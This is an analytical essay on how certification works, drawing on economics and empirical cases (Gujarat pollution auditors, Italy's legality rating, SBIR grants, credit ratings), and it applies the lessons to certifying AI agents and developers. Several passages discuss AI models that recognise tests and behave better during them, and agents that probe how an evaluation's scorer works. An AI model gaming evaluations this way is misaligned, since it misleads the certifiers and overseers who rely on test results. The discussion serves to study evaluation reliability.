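Two of Spence's assumptions fit AI poorly. He assumes that employers find out how productive each worker is after hiring them, so they can correct a mistaken belief about education. But the bank may never learn that its developer was careless, and could trust a poor certificate for years. Spence also assumes that applicants are numerous and appear too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, whereas frontier developers are few and sell to the same customers repeatedly. This gives them a reason to be honest that Spence's workers lack.

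### Why a certifier may disclose very little

Unlike Spence's model, the one in Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) includes a certifier that earns money from the signal. Lizzeri found that under certain conditions a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose the values of products to buyers are spread evenly between $0 and $2 million, and each seller knows the value of its own product. The certifier can measure that value exactly. It announces its fee and what it will disclose, and buyers assume that any product without a certificate is worthless.

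If the certifier publishes exact values, sellers whose products are worth less than the fee won't buy certification. The most profitable fee is $1 million, which half the sellers will pay, so the certifier earns an average of $0.5 million per seller. If it instead gives every seller the same certificate, buyers will pay the average value, $1 million, for a certified product. Each seller will pay almost that much to avoid looking worthless, so the certifier earns about twice as much by disclosing nothing. If the worst products would harm buyers, the certifier earns more by excluding them, and the certificate then shows only that a product met a low minimum standard.

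Lizzeri's result depends on strong assumptions. AI buyers would not treat every uncertified model as worthless, because they can try it themselves. Developers do not know all of their own models' faults, so an examiner may find new ones, which Lizzeri's certifier cannot do. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but buyers in the model understand what each certifier's certificate means. A hurried purchasing team may treat all certificates alike, which would let developers benefit from shopping for a lenient certifier.

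Certificates can also stay coarse when sellers choose the test. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, concluded that simple pass/fail certification is then likely to dominate the market. *Coarse Grades*, a study of product labels, gives everyday examples. Underwriters Laboratory, which tests product safety, typically keeps the exact results behind its pass/fail label confidential. The voluntary Energy Star label on American appliances shows only that a product met a standard, but the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its expected energy use. The bank should therefore ask for the agent's score against forged emails, since a pass alone doesn't show whether the agent only just succeeded.

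### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Lizzeri's certifier may disclose little, but it never lies. Auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat often lied, according to a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

Heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Even so, some auditors were apparently inventing the readings. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, well below the researchers' estimate of what proper measurements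 would cost for most plants.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system, and the other plants kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced *back-checks*, in which they repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
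- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the back-checks earned more.

The researchers also had the colleges recheck some plants under the old system, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. They could then compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements, which is rarely possible with certificates.

Under the old system, back-checks found that 44.3% of readings violated the legal limits. Auditors falsely reported 28.8% of all readings as compliant, so at least 65% of the violations passed. In the invented market above, a certified developer would have a 7% chance of being deficient at that false-pass rate. The comparison is only illustrative, because the Gujarat rate is based on readings rather than firms, as in the table. False readings also tended to fall just below the limit, where they attracted little attention. For airborne particles, auditors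 reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but back-checks found only 19% in that range.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting better people. The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, so a pass/fail certificate would not have shown most of the reduction.

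The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four parts, because every plant in the new system received all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not assign it at random. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, an assigned auditor might still skip the measurements if the fee did not cover them.

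*Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, reports that Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since required random assignment in national rules for environmental audits. The rules leave the audit fee to later guidelines, so they do not themselves guarantee central payment, which was part of the experiment.

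A similar arrangement could work for AI where a second examiner can repeat the measurement. A back-checker could run the same forged emails past a preserved copy of the agent. A judgement about whether the developer's managers take safety seriously would be much harder to repeat. AI auditors also need time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is costly. They also note that auditors in concentrated markets may care more about their reputations, although recent American experience suggests that concern for reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight.

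### AI models change faster than certificates

An AI model can change within weeks, while a pollution limit and a factory's chimney may stay the same for years. In June 2026, Anthropic published *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a report on its tests of the two models. About twelve weeks later it released Fable 5.1 (9to5Mac, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*, 2026). A one-year certificate for the June version would then have had about nine months left to run.

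The risks from small updates can add up. Suppose a certified agent starts with a 3.4% chance of being deficient, and the developer updates it six times in a year. If each update has a 3% chance of introducing a serious fault, and none repairs one, the chance of a deficiency rises to about 20%. These numbers are invented, and a careful developer would test each update, but the original certificate is no evidence that the developer did so.

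The models are also becoming more capable, which can make an old test too easy or irrelevant. One common measure of capability is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that this doubles roughly every four months. If that continued, it would grow eightfold during the life of a one-year certificate. By then, a bank might be letting an agent manage a whole month's accounts based on an examination that covered only single invoices.

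### The limits of AI tests

Some tests can no longer measure the most capable models. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level. A certifier could report that such a model can handle tasks of at least 16 hours, but not how much more it can do. That is a serious gap if the standard requires evidence that a model cannot do something dangerous.

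Tests can contain errors that are hard to spot. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, now rates a well-known set of programming problems as flawed. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct answers. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A test with these faults can fail a good model or pass a weak one. This benchmark measures programming ability, but a safety test with an answer key could have both faults.

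A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it can also raise the false-pass rate. Suppose half the deficient developers have such a model and pass 95% of the time, as a developer with a sound model would, while the other half still pass 30% of the time. The overall false-pass rate then rises from 30% to 62.5%, and the chance that a certified developer is deficient doubles from 3.4% to 6.8%.

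It is hard to know how common this is, because a model that hides its behaviour well looks like a sound one. There is evidence that AI agents pay attention to how they are scored. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. That is different from behaving well to pass a safety test, but an agent that can investigate a scorer might also learn what the scorer rewards.

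Auditors in Gujarat faced a similar problem with plant operators, who knew about visits in advance and could have switched on their pollution controls just for the day. Unannounced back-checks made that harder. An AI certifier could similarly examine records of the agent's ordinary work, where the agent has less reason to suspect a test, if it can do so without violating customers' privacy.

Rare failures are difficult to find even when the model behaves normally. Suppose an agent approves one fraudulent payment in every 10,000 payments it processes. A certifier that runs 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. A bank that uses the agent to process 900 payments a day would have a failure about every eleven days.

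If the system passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the certifier can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. For this bank, that could still mean nearly three bad payments a day. The certifier would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. Both calculations assume that the tests resemble the bank's real payments, but fraudsters will look for an unusual invoice that works and send it repeatedly.

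### Certifying only what the examiner can know

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that a certificate should contain only claims that people can feasibly know about an agent, given the state of the science. They doubt, for example, that a certifier could usefully bound the chance that an agent will ever break a safety rule. A certificate that claimed to do so could give readers a false sense of security.

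Their examples of possible claims are narrower. They cover which tools the agent can use, how much it may do without human approval, and how it handles sensitive information. For the bank, a certifier might confirm that the agent can prepare payments but has no credentials to release them. An examiner can check this by inspecting the agent's permissions and trying to get round them. A deficient system is much less likely to pass that examination than to be judged "safe" in general.

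Narrow claims may omit what the bank most wants to know, because no certifier can establish it. The bank could receive accurate statements about permissions and data storage and still not know whether the agent will accept a clever forgery. An experienced examiner's broader judgement might be useful even if it is uncertain. The certifier could include that judgement in the audit report, with the reasons for it and the degree of confidence, and leave it out of the certificate.

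Chan and colleagues add that a reader must be able to verify that the certificate belongs to the agent in use. Two copies of the same model can behave differently if they have different tools, instructions or memories of earlier work. If the certifier examined a copy that could only read invoices, but a bank uses a copy that can also send emails, the certificate is for a different agent.

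## What lenders and investors did when governments certified firms

Government certificates for AI developers are too new for anyone to have measured how lenders respond to them. But governments have long certified other kinds of firms, and economists have studied how banks and investors responded.

These studies try to measure the *certification effect*, which is the change in loans, prices or investment that the certificate itself causes. Suppose a state certifies a small manufacturer and gives it a grant of €200,000, and the manufacturer's bank then lowers its interest rate from 7% to 6%. The bank may have learned something new from the certificate, which would be a certification effect. But it may instead be responding to the extra €200,000, or to a very good year that also helped the manufacturer win the grant. The difference matters for AI because a safety certificate would usually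 come without money.

A lower interest rate also doesn't show that the bank was right to trust the certificate, so a researcher has to check whether certified borrowers later defaulted less often than similar borrowers without one.

### Italy's legality rating

Italy's *legality rating* is the closest of these schemes to a pure certificate, because the state pays nothing to the firms that obtain it. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, awards one to three stars to firms with a record of lawful conduct. *Ethical Behaviour and Corporate Financing. The Case of 'Legality Rating'* (Doni, Masserini and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to associations of entrepreneurs in Sicily. Parliament adopted it in 2012, partly to help honest firms borrow in places where corruption and organised crime make banks wary of lending.

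AGCM's *Regolamento attuativo in materia di rating di legalità* (2026) sets out the current rules. A firm can apply if it operates in Italy, has a turnover of at least €2 million and has been on an official business register for at least two years. To get one star, it needs a clean record. The AGCM will normally refuse a firm if a court has convicted its owner or a director of a listed offence, such as a tax crime or fraudulent bankruptcy, even if an appeal is pending. Recent fines for breaking competition law, unpaid taxes above a small threshold and bans from public contracts also rule a firm out. The rules cover people who left in the year before the application, so a firm usually cannot qualify by dismissing a convicted director just before it applies.

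Firms earn a plus sign for each of several further practices, such as having an anti-corruption programme or a compliance department, and an extra star for every three plus signs. These practices are harder to judge than a criminal record, so the first star gives a bank more reliable information than the other two.

A firm's legal representative declares that the firm meets the criteria, and can be prosecuted for lying. The AGCM can ask other public bodies to confirm the declaration, but if one doesn't answer within 45 days, the declaration counts as confirmed by that body. Every year the AGCM also sends the names of 10% of rated firms to Italy's financial police, who check their taxes and social security contributions. The rating is therefore partly a self-declaration with spot checks, which is less worrying here than it would be for AI safety because courts and tax offices already hold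 most of the relevant records.

Ratings awarded since 16 March 2026 last three years, up from two. The AGCM revokes a firm's rating if the firm stops meeting a basic requirement. The firm must report the change within 30 days, and a firm that hides it must wait an extra 18 months before reapplying. A public register shows each firm's score, expiry date and any suspension or revocation, so a bank can quickly check a borrower's claim.

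### What the law asks of banks

Researchers disagree about whether Italian banks have to reward rated firms. Doni and colleagues write that banks are "required to favour" them. Acconcia, Alfano and colleagues (2021), in *Public Certification to Fight against Illegality*, write that the government encourages but does not compel banks to lower the cost of credit.

The ministerial decree, MEF-MISE's *D.M. 20 febbraio 2014, n. 57* (2014), mostly supports Acconcia and colleagues. Banks must consider the rating when they review a loan application, which is meant to make the review quicker and cheaper. They must also include it among the variables they use to decide whether to lend. But they have to reflect it in the interest rate and other terms only where they find it relevant to the credit relationship. A bank that gives better terms because of the rating must later check that the firm still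 holds it.

By 30 April each year, a bank must send the Bank of Italy a detailed report on the cases in which the rating made no difference, explaining why, and publish the report on its website. Banca Sistema, for example, reported in *Rating di legalità* that the rating had not influenced its factoring business in 2024. A factoring company buys a firm's unpaid invoices, so it may care more about whether the firm's customers will pay than about the firm's own record.

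This duty gives banks a mild incentive to record a benefit even when they have learned nothing from the rating. A certificate without such a duty might have less effect on lenders.

Public funders have less choice. When they offer grants or other financial support, the decree requires them to give rated applicants priority in the ranking, extra points or a reserved share of the money. The rating therefore improves a firm's chances of getting public money. If a rated firm buys new machines, it may have paid for them with a regional grant rather than a loan from a bank that trusted the rating.

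### Rated firms invested slightly more

Acconcia and colleagues used company accounts from 2009 to 2019 to study about 10,000 firms, nearly all those that had obtained the rating. They measured how much each firm's tangible capital, such as buildings, machines and vehicles, changed as a share of total assets in the year of its first rating.

They summarise the increase as 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. For a firm with €10 million in assets, that would be €30,000 to €60,000 of extra equipment. The estimate for the whole sample is just below that range, at about 0.26 points. Firms that make equipment or provide transport had a larger increase, about 0.67 points over two years, while construction firms and makers of consumer goods showed no clear effect.

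Capital did not rise when firms renewed their ratings. Acconcia and colleagues take this as a sign that the rating works by informing banks, since banks learn little new from a renewal.

Another possible explanation is that firms choose when to apply. A firm that plans to buy machines next year has good reason to get the rating before it asks for a loan. By the time of the renewal, the machines may already be in place. Investment would then rise after the first rating and not after the renewal, even if the bank ignored both ratings. Acconcia and colleagues controlled for the previous year's investment, which helps account for firms that delayed spending while they waited for the rating, but does not show what firms planned to invest. They also did not compare rated firms with firms that never obtained the rating. Comparing firms just above and just below the €2 million turnover threshold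 might help, because those below it could not apply, whatever their investment plans.

The differences between provinces are better evidence for the information explanation. Acconcia and colleagues compared provinces by the number of *notices of protest*, which formally record that someone has failed to pay a bill or promissory note. Banks find it harder to identify reliable borrowers where such failures are common. Among equipment, transport and distribution firms, capital rose by about 0.3 points in a province with relatively few protests (the 25th percentile) and about 1 point in a province with many (the 75th percentile). Firms in every province plan their investments, so planning alone does not obviously explain this gap. It might if firms in provinces with many protests apply for certification only when they already have a particular loan in mind.

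The estimated effect was also about twice as large in the South of Italy (0.46 points) as in the North (0.23 points), but both estimates are imprecise and the difference could be due to chance.

Acconcia and colleagues inferred what the banks did from what the firms bought. They did not measure interest rates or defaults, so their results cannot show whether any extra lending was sound.

### What the banks reported

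In data that the Bank of Italy collects from banks, the share of rated borrowers that received some benefit from the rating rose from 34% in 2016 to 48% in 2018 (Banca d'Italia, 2019). By 2023 it was 69.8% of 19,349 borrowers (Banca d'Italia, 2024). Acconcia and colleagues' figure of about half covers 2015 to 2019.

The 2023 figures separate firms that were new to their bank from existing clients. A firm could receive more than one benefit.

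| Rated firms that received finance in 2023 | New clients | Existing clients |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 2,284 | 17,065 |
| Received any benefit from the rating | 50% | 72% |
| Quicker review | 36% | 48% |
| Cheaper review | 26% | 20% |
| Better financial terms | 23% | 56% |
| Rating did not help the bank's review | 28% | 11% |

The table shows that new clients gained less than existing clients on financial terms. If the rating mattered mainly because it informed banks, new clients should have gained the most, since the banks knew least about them. Differences in who asked for a benefit cannot explain the gap, because 16% of new clients had not asked, compared with 14% of existing clients.

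The way banks report may explain part of it. An existing client who renegotiates a loan often has a good repayment record, and the bank might have offered better terms anyway. If the bank attributes those terms to the rating, it has one fewer case to explain to the Bank of Italy. The figures show how often banks said the rating helped, but without a comparison with similar unrated firms, they don't show how often it did.

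The banks still assessed the creditworthiness of rated firms. In 2023 they turned down 392 of them, mostly because they were not creditworthy enough. That is only 2% of rated applicants, but without the refusal rate for similar unrated firms, there is no way to tell whether the rating helped the other 98%.

### Do rated firms behave better, or were they good already?

Doni and colleagues compare firms with and without the rating in a sample of 3,905 private companies. They use *propensity score matching*, which uses a firm's known characteristics to estimate how likely it is to hold the rating, then compares holders with non-holders that had a similar likelihood. They conclude that the rating lowers the cost of debt and improves access to bank finance, and that rated firms need less equity.

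Researchers can match firms only on characteristics they can observe. Suppose two manufacturers have the same size, age and profits, but one has an unusually careful finance director. That firm is more likely to apply for the rating, and its bank is more likely to offer it a good interest rate whether or not it applies. The researchers would then wrongly attribute the difference in interest rates to the rating. The study also concerns financing, so it cannot show whether the rated firms were more likely to repay.

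It is also hard to tell whether the rating improves conduct. Firms with bad records cannot get it, so rated firms should have cleaner records than the average firm even if the rating changes no one's behaviour. Acconcia and colleagues expect firms to take more care to repay their loans so that they can keep the rating, but they do not test this. Doni and colleagues cite research that links the rating to good governance and more efficient production, but good managers could achieve both without the rating.

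Counting convictions would not settle the matter either, because the AGCM revokes a firm's rating when its director is convicted. The firms that still hold the rating will therefore always look law-abiding. A fairer test would compare changes in conduct at every firm that ever obtained the rating, including those that lost it, with changes at similar firms that never applied. It would also need to measure conduct that the rating does not require, such as paying suppliers on time.

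If the rating only identifies firms that were already honest, it helps a bank choose borrowers. If firms behave well to keep the rating, the bank should watch those that let it lapse, because their conduct could then get worse.

### When the bank hardly knows the borrower

*Information Asymmetry, External Certification, and the Cost of Bank Debt* (Bellucci, Borisov and colleagues, 2022) uses a large regional bank's own loan records, which the studies of the legality rating lacked. The records cover credit lines to small and medium-sized firms in two provinces of the Marche region in central Italy.

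In 2005 the regional government held a competition for research subsidies. Independent experts scored 193 applications, and the government funded 103 of them, with an average subsidy of about €200,000. It published the names of the winners but not the losers. Any bank could therefore learn that experts had judged a winning firm's project sound.

Bellucci and colleagues compared how the bank's interest rates changed between 2004 and 2006 for borrowers that won a subsidy and for those that did not. This comparison removes the effect of any differences between the two groups that stayed constant over the period. They then asked whether the result depended on how long the bank had known the borrower.

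On average, winning made no significant difference to the interest rate, but winners without an established relationship with the bank did pay less. The public signal mattered less as the bank got to know a borrower. Bellucci and colleagues put the reduction at about 3% for a borrower with no established relationship and about 1.2% for one that had been with the bank for a year.

The size of the effect is less clear than the pattern, because the paper's introduction does not specify whether these figures are percentages of the interest rate or percentage points. For a firm that pays 8% on a €100,000 credit line, a 3% reduction in the rate would save €240 a year, while a reduction of three percentage points would save €3,000.

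This is better evidence than the Bank of Italy's survey because it has a comparison group, though the data come from one bank and are about twenty years old. The researchers found no difference between future winners and other borrowers in the year before the award. They calculated that a hidden factor would have to more than double a firm's odds of winning to overturn the result.

The region paid 35% of each project's eligible costs, and that money may have made a firm a safer borrower whatever the experts thought of it. But if the money had been the main reason for the lower rates, the bank's long-standing clients should have benefited too. Information is therefore the more likely explanation, unless the newer clients also needed cash the most.

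The bank may also have been responding to its competitors. In the average town where it had a branch, it faced 14 other banks, all of which could read the list of winners. A new client that had just won could easily have moved to another bank, so the bank had a reason to cut the rate even if the award had not changed its own opinion of the client. In that case the award would still have caused the lower rate, but by informing rival lenders.

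Interest rates reflect what the bank expected, so they don't measure whether the winners repaid their loans more reliably than other borrowers.

### Certificates that come with guarantees, loans or subsidies

In other schemes, the effect of certification is harder to separate from that of financial support. Portugal's SME-Leader scheme gives a public label to small and medium-sized firms with good accounts and credit ratings. Bonfim, Custódio and Raposo found that certified firms pay lower interest rates, and Bellucci and colleagues quote that study's estimate of the certification effect as 1.8% to 2.1%. Unlike the Marche subsidy, the label was associated with lower rates for the average firm.

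However, the Portuguese scheme also involves mutual guarantee societies, which promise to cover part of a bank's loss if a borrower defaults. A bank with this guarantee can charge less without learning anything about the firm. It may also take less care, as the head of Italy's financial intelligence unit said in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Banche* about guaranteed pandemic loans. Interest rates alone therefore cannot show whether labelled firms were better borrowers. To find out, researchers would need to compare defaults on loans without a guarantee.

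In *A Beacon in the Night* (2018), Martí and Quas studied whether a *participative loan* from the Spanish government also acts as a certificate that a small firm can show to banks. The interest on such a loan depends partly on the borrower's profits, and the state is repaid only after the other creditors.

A state loan could serve as certification if the state examines a firm before lending to it. But the loan also protects the firm's other lenders, because they are repaid before the state. Suppose a firm owes €100,000 to a bank and €50,000 to the state, and fails with assets worth €110,000. The bank recovers all its money, and the state gets the remaining €10,000. A bank might therefore lend more to such a firm even if it thought the state's examination was worthless. Even if firms with these loans do borrow more, that does not show how much of the debt they repay.

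Evidence from China's research subsidies is also hard to interpret. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied whether the subsidies help innovative young firms get bank loans, and Bellucci and colleagues count the study among those that find a benefit. But a subsidy gives a firm money, which makes it better able to repay. And because the state owns many of China's largest banks, a loan officer might treat the subsidy as a hint about which firms the government wants to support. The bank might then lend without having learned whether the firm was sound.

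Acconcia and colleagues answer the same objection to the legality rating by arguing that the AGCM applies objective requirements and that nothing compels Italian banks to charge rated firms less for credit. That answer is reasonable for a certificate based on criminal records and tax debts, but it would be weaker for one based on officials' opinion of a firm's prospects.

### Venture capital and American research grants

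The best evidence on equity investors comes from the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, through which US government agencies pay small firms to develop new technology. Two well-known studies found that the grants attracted venture capital, but their explanations differ.

In *The Government as Venture Capitalist* (1999), Lerner compared firms that won Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) awards with similar firms that did not, over about a decade. The winners were more likely to attract venture capital. They also grew faster, but only in areas that already had a lot of venture capital. Firms that won several awards did no better than firms that won fewer, though they should have if the money had made the difference. This suggests that the award worked partly as a certificate that reassured investors who could not judge the technology themselves.

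Government officials chose the winners, which weakens this comparison. If they chose well, the winners would have grown faster than the other firms even without an award. Repeated awards are also an imperfect test of whether money matters, because some firms become good at winning grants without ever selling much.

Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) addresses the selection problem with a *regression discontinuity* design. It uses the US Department of Energy's rankings of applicants to compare firms just above the cut-off in each competition, which won a grant, with otherwise similar firms just below it, which did not. A first-stage grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital, from about 10% to 19%.

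This comparison alone cannot separate the effect of the certificate from that of the money, because the winners received both. Howell argues that the money was more important. The officials' rankings hardly predicted which firms would succeed, so investors had little to learn from them. The grants also had a stronger effect on firms short of funds. Howell concludes that the grants helped because they paid for prototypes, which let firms show investors that their technology worked.

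Howell's evidence on whether the grants caused the investment is stronger and more direct than the evidence on why, because winning was almost a matter of luck for firms near the cut-off. Investors might have believed that the officials were good judges even if they weren't, and the history of website privacy seals suggests that such a belief can attract money for years. The ideal experiment would give some firms the award without the money and others the money without any announcement.

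Both studies tracked investment and growth, not loan repayments. If Howell is right, an AI certificate without funding probably would not attract much investment. It still could if the examination served the same purpose as the prototype, by giving investors test results they would otherwise lack.

### What carries over to AI developers

The Italian studies suggest that a certificate matters most to lenders who know little about a firm and cannot easily learn more. Frontier developers are large companies that journalists, regulators and rival firms watch closely, and their major investors can hire experts and demand meetings with management. A certificate showing only that a developer keeps proper records and has no convictions would probably have very little effect on these investors.

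The effect of a certificate on an established relationship depends on whether it covers something the relationship does not reveal. The Marche bank learned about its clients by watching payments go in and out of their accounts, which was directly relevant to whether they would repay. An investor in an AI developer can study its revenue for years without finding out who can copy the model's weights. A safety certificate might provide that kind of information if the examiner had good access to the developer's systems and staff.

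The legality rating also covers facts that are much easier to verify than AI safety. A court can confirm whether a director has a conviction. Even then, the rating describes the firm's past, and the bank still has to judge whether the firm will repay. An AI safety certificate would have to support a prediction about models that the developer may not have built yet.

Italian banks lent to more than 19,000 rated firms in 2023, so they could in principle learn from experience how often such firms default. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a lender would have very little experience to learn from before a serious accident. It would have to judge the certificate by how the examiner worked rather than by past results.

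Most AI schemes also would not push lenders to respond as Italy does. Italian banks have to consider the rating and explain why if it does not affect their decision. Under California's law, the state expressly does not endorse any AI system, and an investor can ignore an auditor's report without telling anyone.

Smaller AI companies are more like the firms in these studies. Suppose a company with thirty employees builds an invoice-reading agent on top of another developer's model and asks a local bank for its first loan. The bank has never dealt with the company and has nobody who can assess its software. A certificate confirming checkable facts, such as how the company stores its clients' data and whether it has reported past incidents, could plausibly save the bank time and get the company a better rate. The bank would still have to find out for itself whether the company can repay.

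## Whether relying parties stop making their own checks

Economists have modelled when a certificate leads a relying party to stop making its own checks, and there is evidence from several industries about what people do in practice.

### Why a good certificate makes private research less valuable

Economists measure information by its *precision*, which is higher when the information tends to be closer to the truth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's expected loss from misjudging a developer is $400,000 divided by the total precision of its information. Each week of its own checks costs $4,000 and adds one unit of precision. The bank should stop at ten units, because an eleventh would reduce the expected loss by only about $3,600.

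If the bank starts with two units of information, it does eight weeks of checks to reach ten. A certificate that provides three units cuts the checks to five weeks and saves the bank $12,000, but the bank still ends with ten units. It ends with more only if the certificate provides more than eight units, in which case it does no checks of its own.

Colombo, Femminis and Pavan (2014), in *Information Acquisition and Welfare*, study a more general version in which people also care about what others do. Szkup (2012), in *Information Acquisition and Welfare*, a set of slides on an earlier draft, gives the main result. In simplified form, it is:

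private precision = A − (public precision) / (1 − α)

A is larger when the stakes are high and checking takes little time or money. α measures how much each person wants to act as others do. In the example above, A is 10 and α is zero, so each unit of public information replaces one unit of private information.

If α is 0.2, each public unit replaces 1.25 private ones. Without the certificate, the bank does 7.5 weeks of checks and has 9.5 units in total. With it, the bank does 3.75 weeks of checks and has 8.75 units, so it knows less. A purchasing manager could well have this motive, since a failure that hits every bank at once is easier to excuse than one that hits only the manager's own.

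These examples assume that every week of checking costs the same. In Szkup's version, the first checks cost almost nothing and later ones cost more and more. People then reduce their checking less sharply and never stop completely.

Colombo and colleagues also show that people who make efficient use of their information do not necessarily collect an efficient amount of it.

The model also assumes that everyone knows how precise the public information is. Suppose the bank believes the certificate is worth six units when it is worth only one. The bank cuts its checks from eight weeks to two and ends with five units instead of ten, which doubles its expected loss from $40,000 to $80,000. Such misplaced trust is a greater danger than the reduction in checks that the model predicts.

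### When a certificate makes private research more valuable

Some checks are more useful when a certificate is also available. *When are signals complements or substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2013) calls two pieces of information *complements* if each is more valuable when the other is available, whatever decision someone has to make.

For example, a certifier might find that an AI agent handles payments safely only while a setting that requires human approval is switched on. That finding helps a bank decide whether to use the agent only if the bank knows whether the setting is on in its own copy. The certificate therefore gives the bank a new reason to check the setting, since the check would be of little use if nobody had tested whether the setting works.

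Financial markets may produce a similar effect for a different reason. *The Crowding-in Effect of Public Information on Private Information Acquisition* (Aoyagi, 2024) models a trader who researches a company and then buys its shares. The dealers who set the price watch orders for signs of what traders know, so a large order pushes the price up before the trader can profit much. If a free public report appears, the dealers pay less attention to orders. The trader can then buy more at a good price, which makes private research more profitable. But if the public report is too good, the trader has little left to discover. Private research therefore rises at first as public information improves, and then falls.

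An investor in an AI developer might behave like this trader, but a bank choosing software has no share price to worry about. Aoyagi lists five studies of real markets that are consistent with public information discouraging private research and four that found the opposite, so it is unclear how common the effect is.

### Credit ratings became legal requirements

Credit ratings offer the longest record of official reliance on private examiners. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. In 1931 an American bank regulator let banks value bonds rated BBB or better at their original cost but required them to value lower-rated bonds at market prices. From 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, recognised particular agencies whose ratings counted under its rules. Other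 regulators then used the SEC's list of agencies.

An investor could therefore need a good rating to satisfy a rule even if it thought the rating was worthless. In February 2003 the SEC recognised a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS). *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) used this change to separate the legal effect of a rating from the information in it. DBRS published ratings before the SEC recognised it, so investors who valued its opinion could already use it.

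After the recognition, bond yields moved in the direction that the DBRS rating implied. A DBRS rating one notch higher was associated with a cost of debt 0.39 percentage points lower, which would save a firm $390,000 a year on $100 million of borrowing. The effect came from cases in which DBRS had rated a bond higher than the other agencies had, so its rating could now help the bond meet a legal requirement.

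This is good causal evidence that official status changes prices, because the same ratings existed before and after the SEC's decision. It does not show that investors made fewer checks or lost money. Another possible explanation is that recognition persuaded investors that DBRS was competent, and so acted as a certification of the agency itself, but this fits less well with an effect that depended on how DBRS's rating compared with other agencies' ratings.

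An AI certificate could gain the same kind of value. If a regulator allowed banks to use only certified agents, developers would pay for certificates even if no bank learned anything from them. A high price for certified products would then be poor evidence that buyers trusted the examiners.

### What buyers of mortgage securities knew

The mortgage securities sold before the 2008 financial crisis are the best-known case of misplaced reliance on ratings. An issuer pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments in layers, called *tranches*. The tranches with the highest rating, AAA, were paid first. Lower tranches took losses sooner, so their buyers demanded higher yields.

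Adelino (2009), in *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?*, tested whether buyers knew more than the ratings showed. If they did, the securities they bought at unusually high yields should have performed worse than others with the same rating. This was true of securities rated below AAA, which suggests that their buyers had done some research of their own. Among AAA securities, the initial yield did not predict which would perform badly.

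This is what we would expect if AAA buyers had replaced their own checks with the rating. But Adelino's evidence is a correlation and does not directly show how buyers made their decisions. Even if they had doubted the rating, they may have had little reason to do research, because yields on AAA tranches were low and picking the best ones would have gained them little. No comparison shows what the same buyers would have done without ratings.

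Echeverry (2017) instead concludes that the errors came from investors in poorly documented deals, whichever tranche they bought. The study used market prices to infer how closely investors expected defaults to move together, then tested whether those expectations predicted later downgrades. Prices of AAA tranches were at least as informative as those of junior tranches, whether lenders had documented the borrowers' finances fully or poorly. On this view, a buyer who tried to check a poorly documented deal would have had little reliable information.

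The ratings did reflect some differences in risk. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010), in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, examined deals from 2001 to 2007 and found that riskier pools of mortgages had a smaller share of highly rated securities. Investors therefore had some reason to use the ratings, which makes it harder to say how much checking of their own would have been enough.

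How badly reliance on credit ratings turned out depends on the measure. NBER's *The Credit Rating Crisis* reports that Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches of pooled debt in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA. Yet Ospina and Uhlig (2018) calculate in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* that AAA mortgage securities had lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. The figures cover different sets of securities, and a downgrade reflects a changed opinion about future losses, which may never occur. But even a small loss can ruin a heavily indebted investor. At that average loss, a firm that had bought $100 million of these securities with $3 million of its own money and borrowed the rest would have lost more than three-quarters of its own money.

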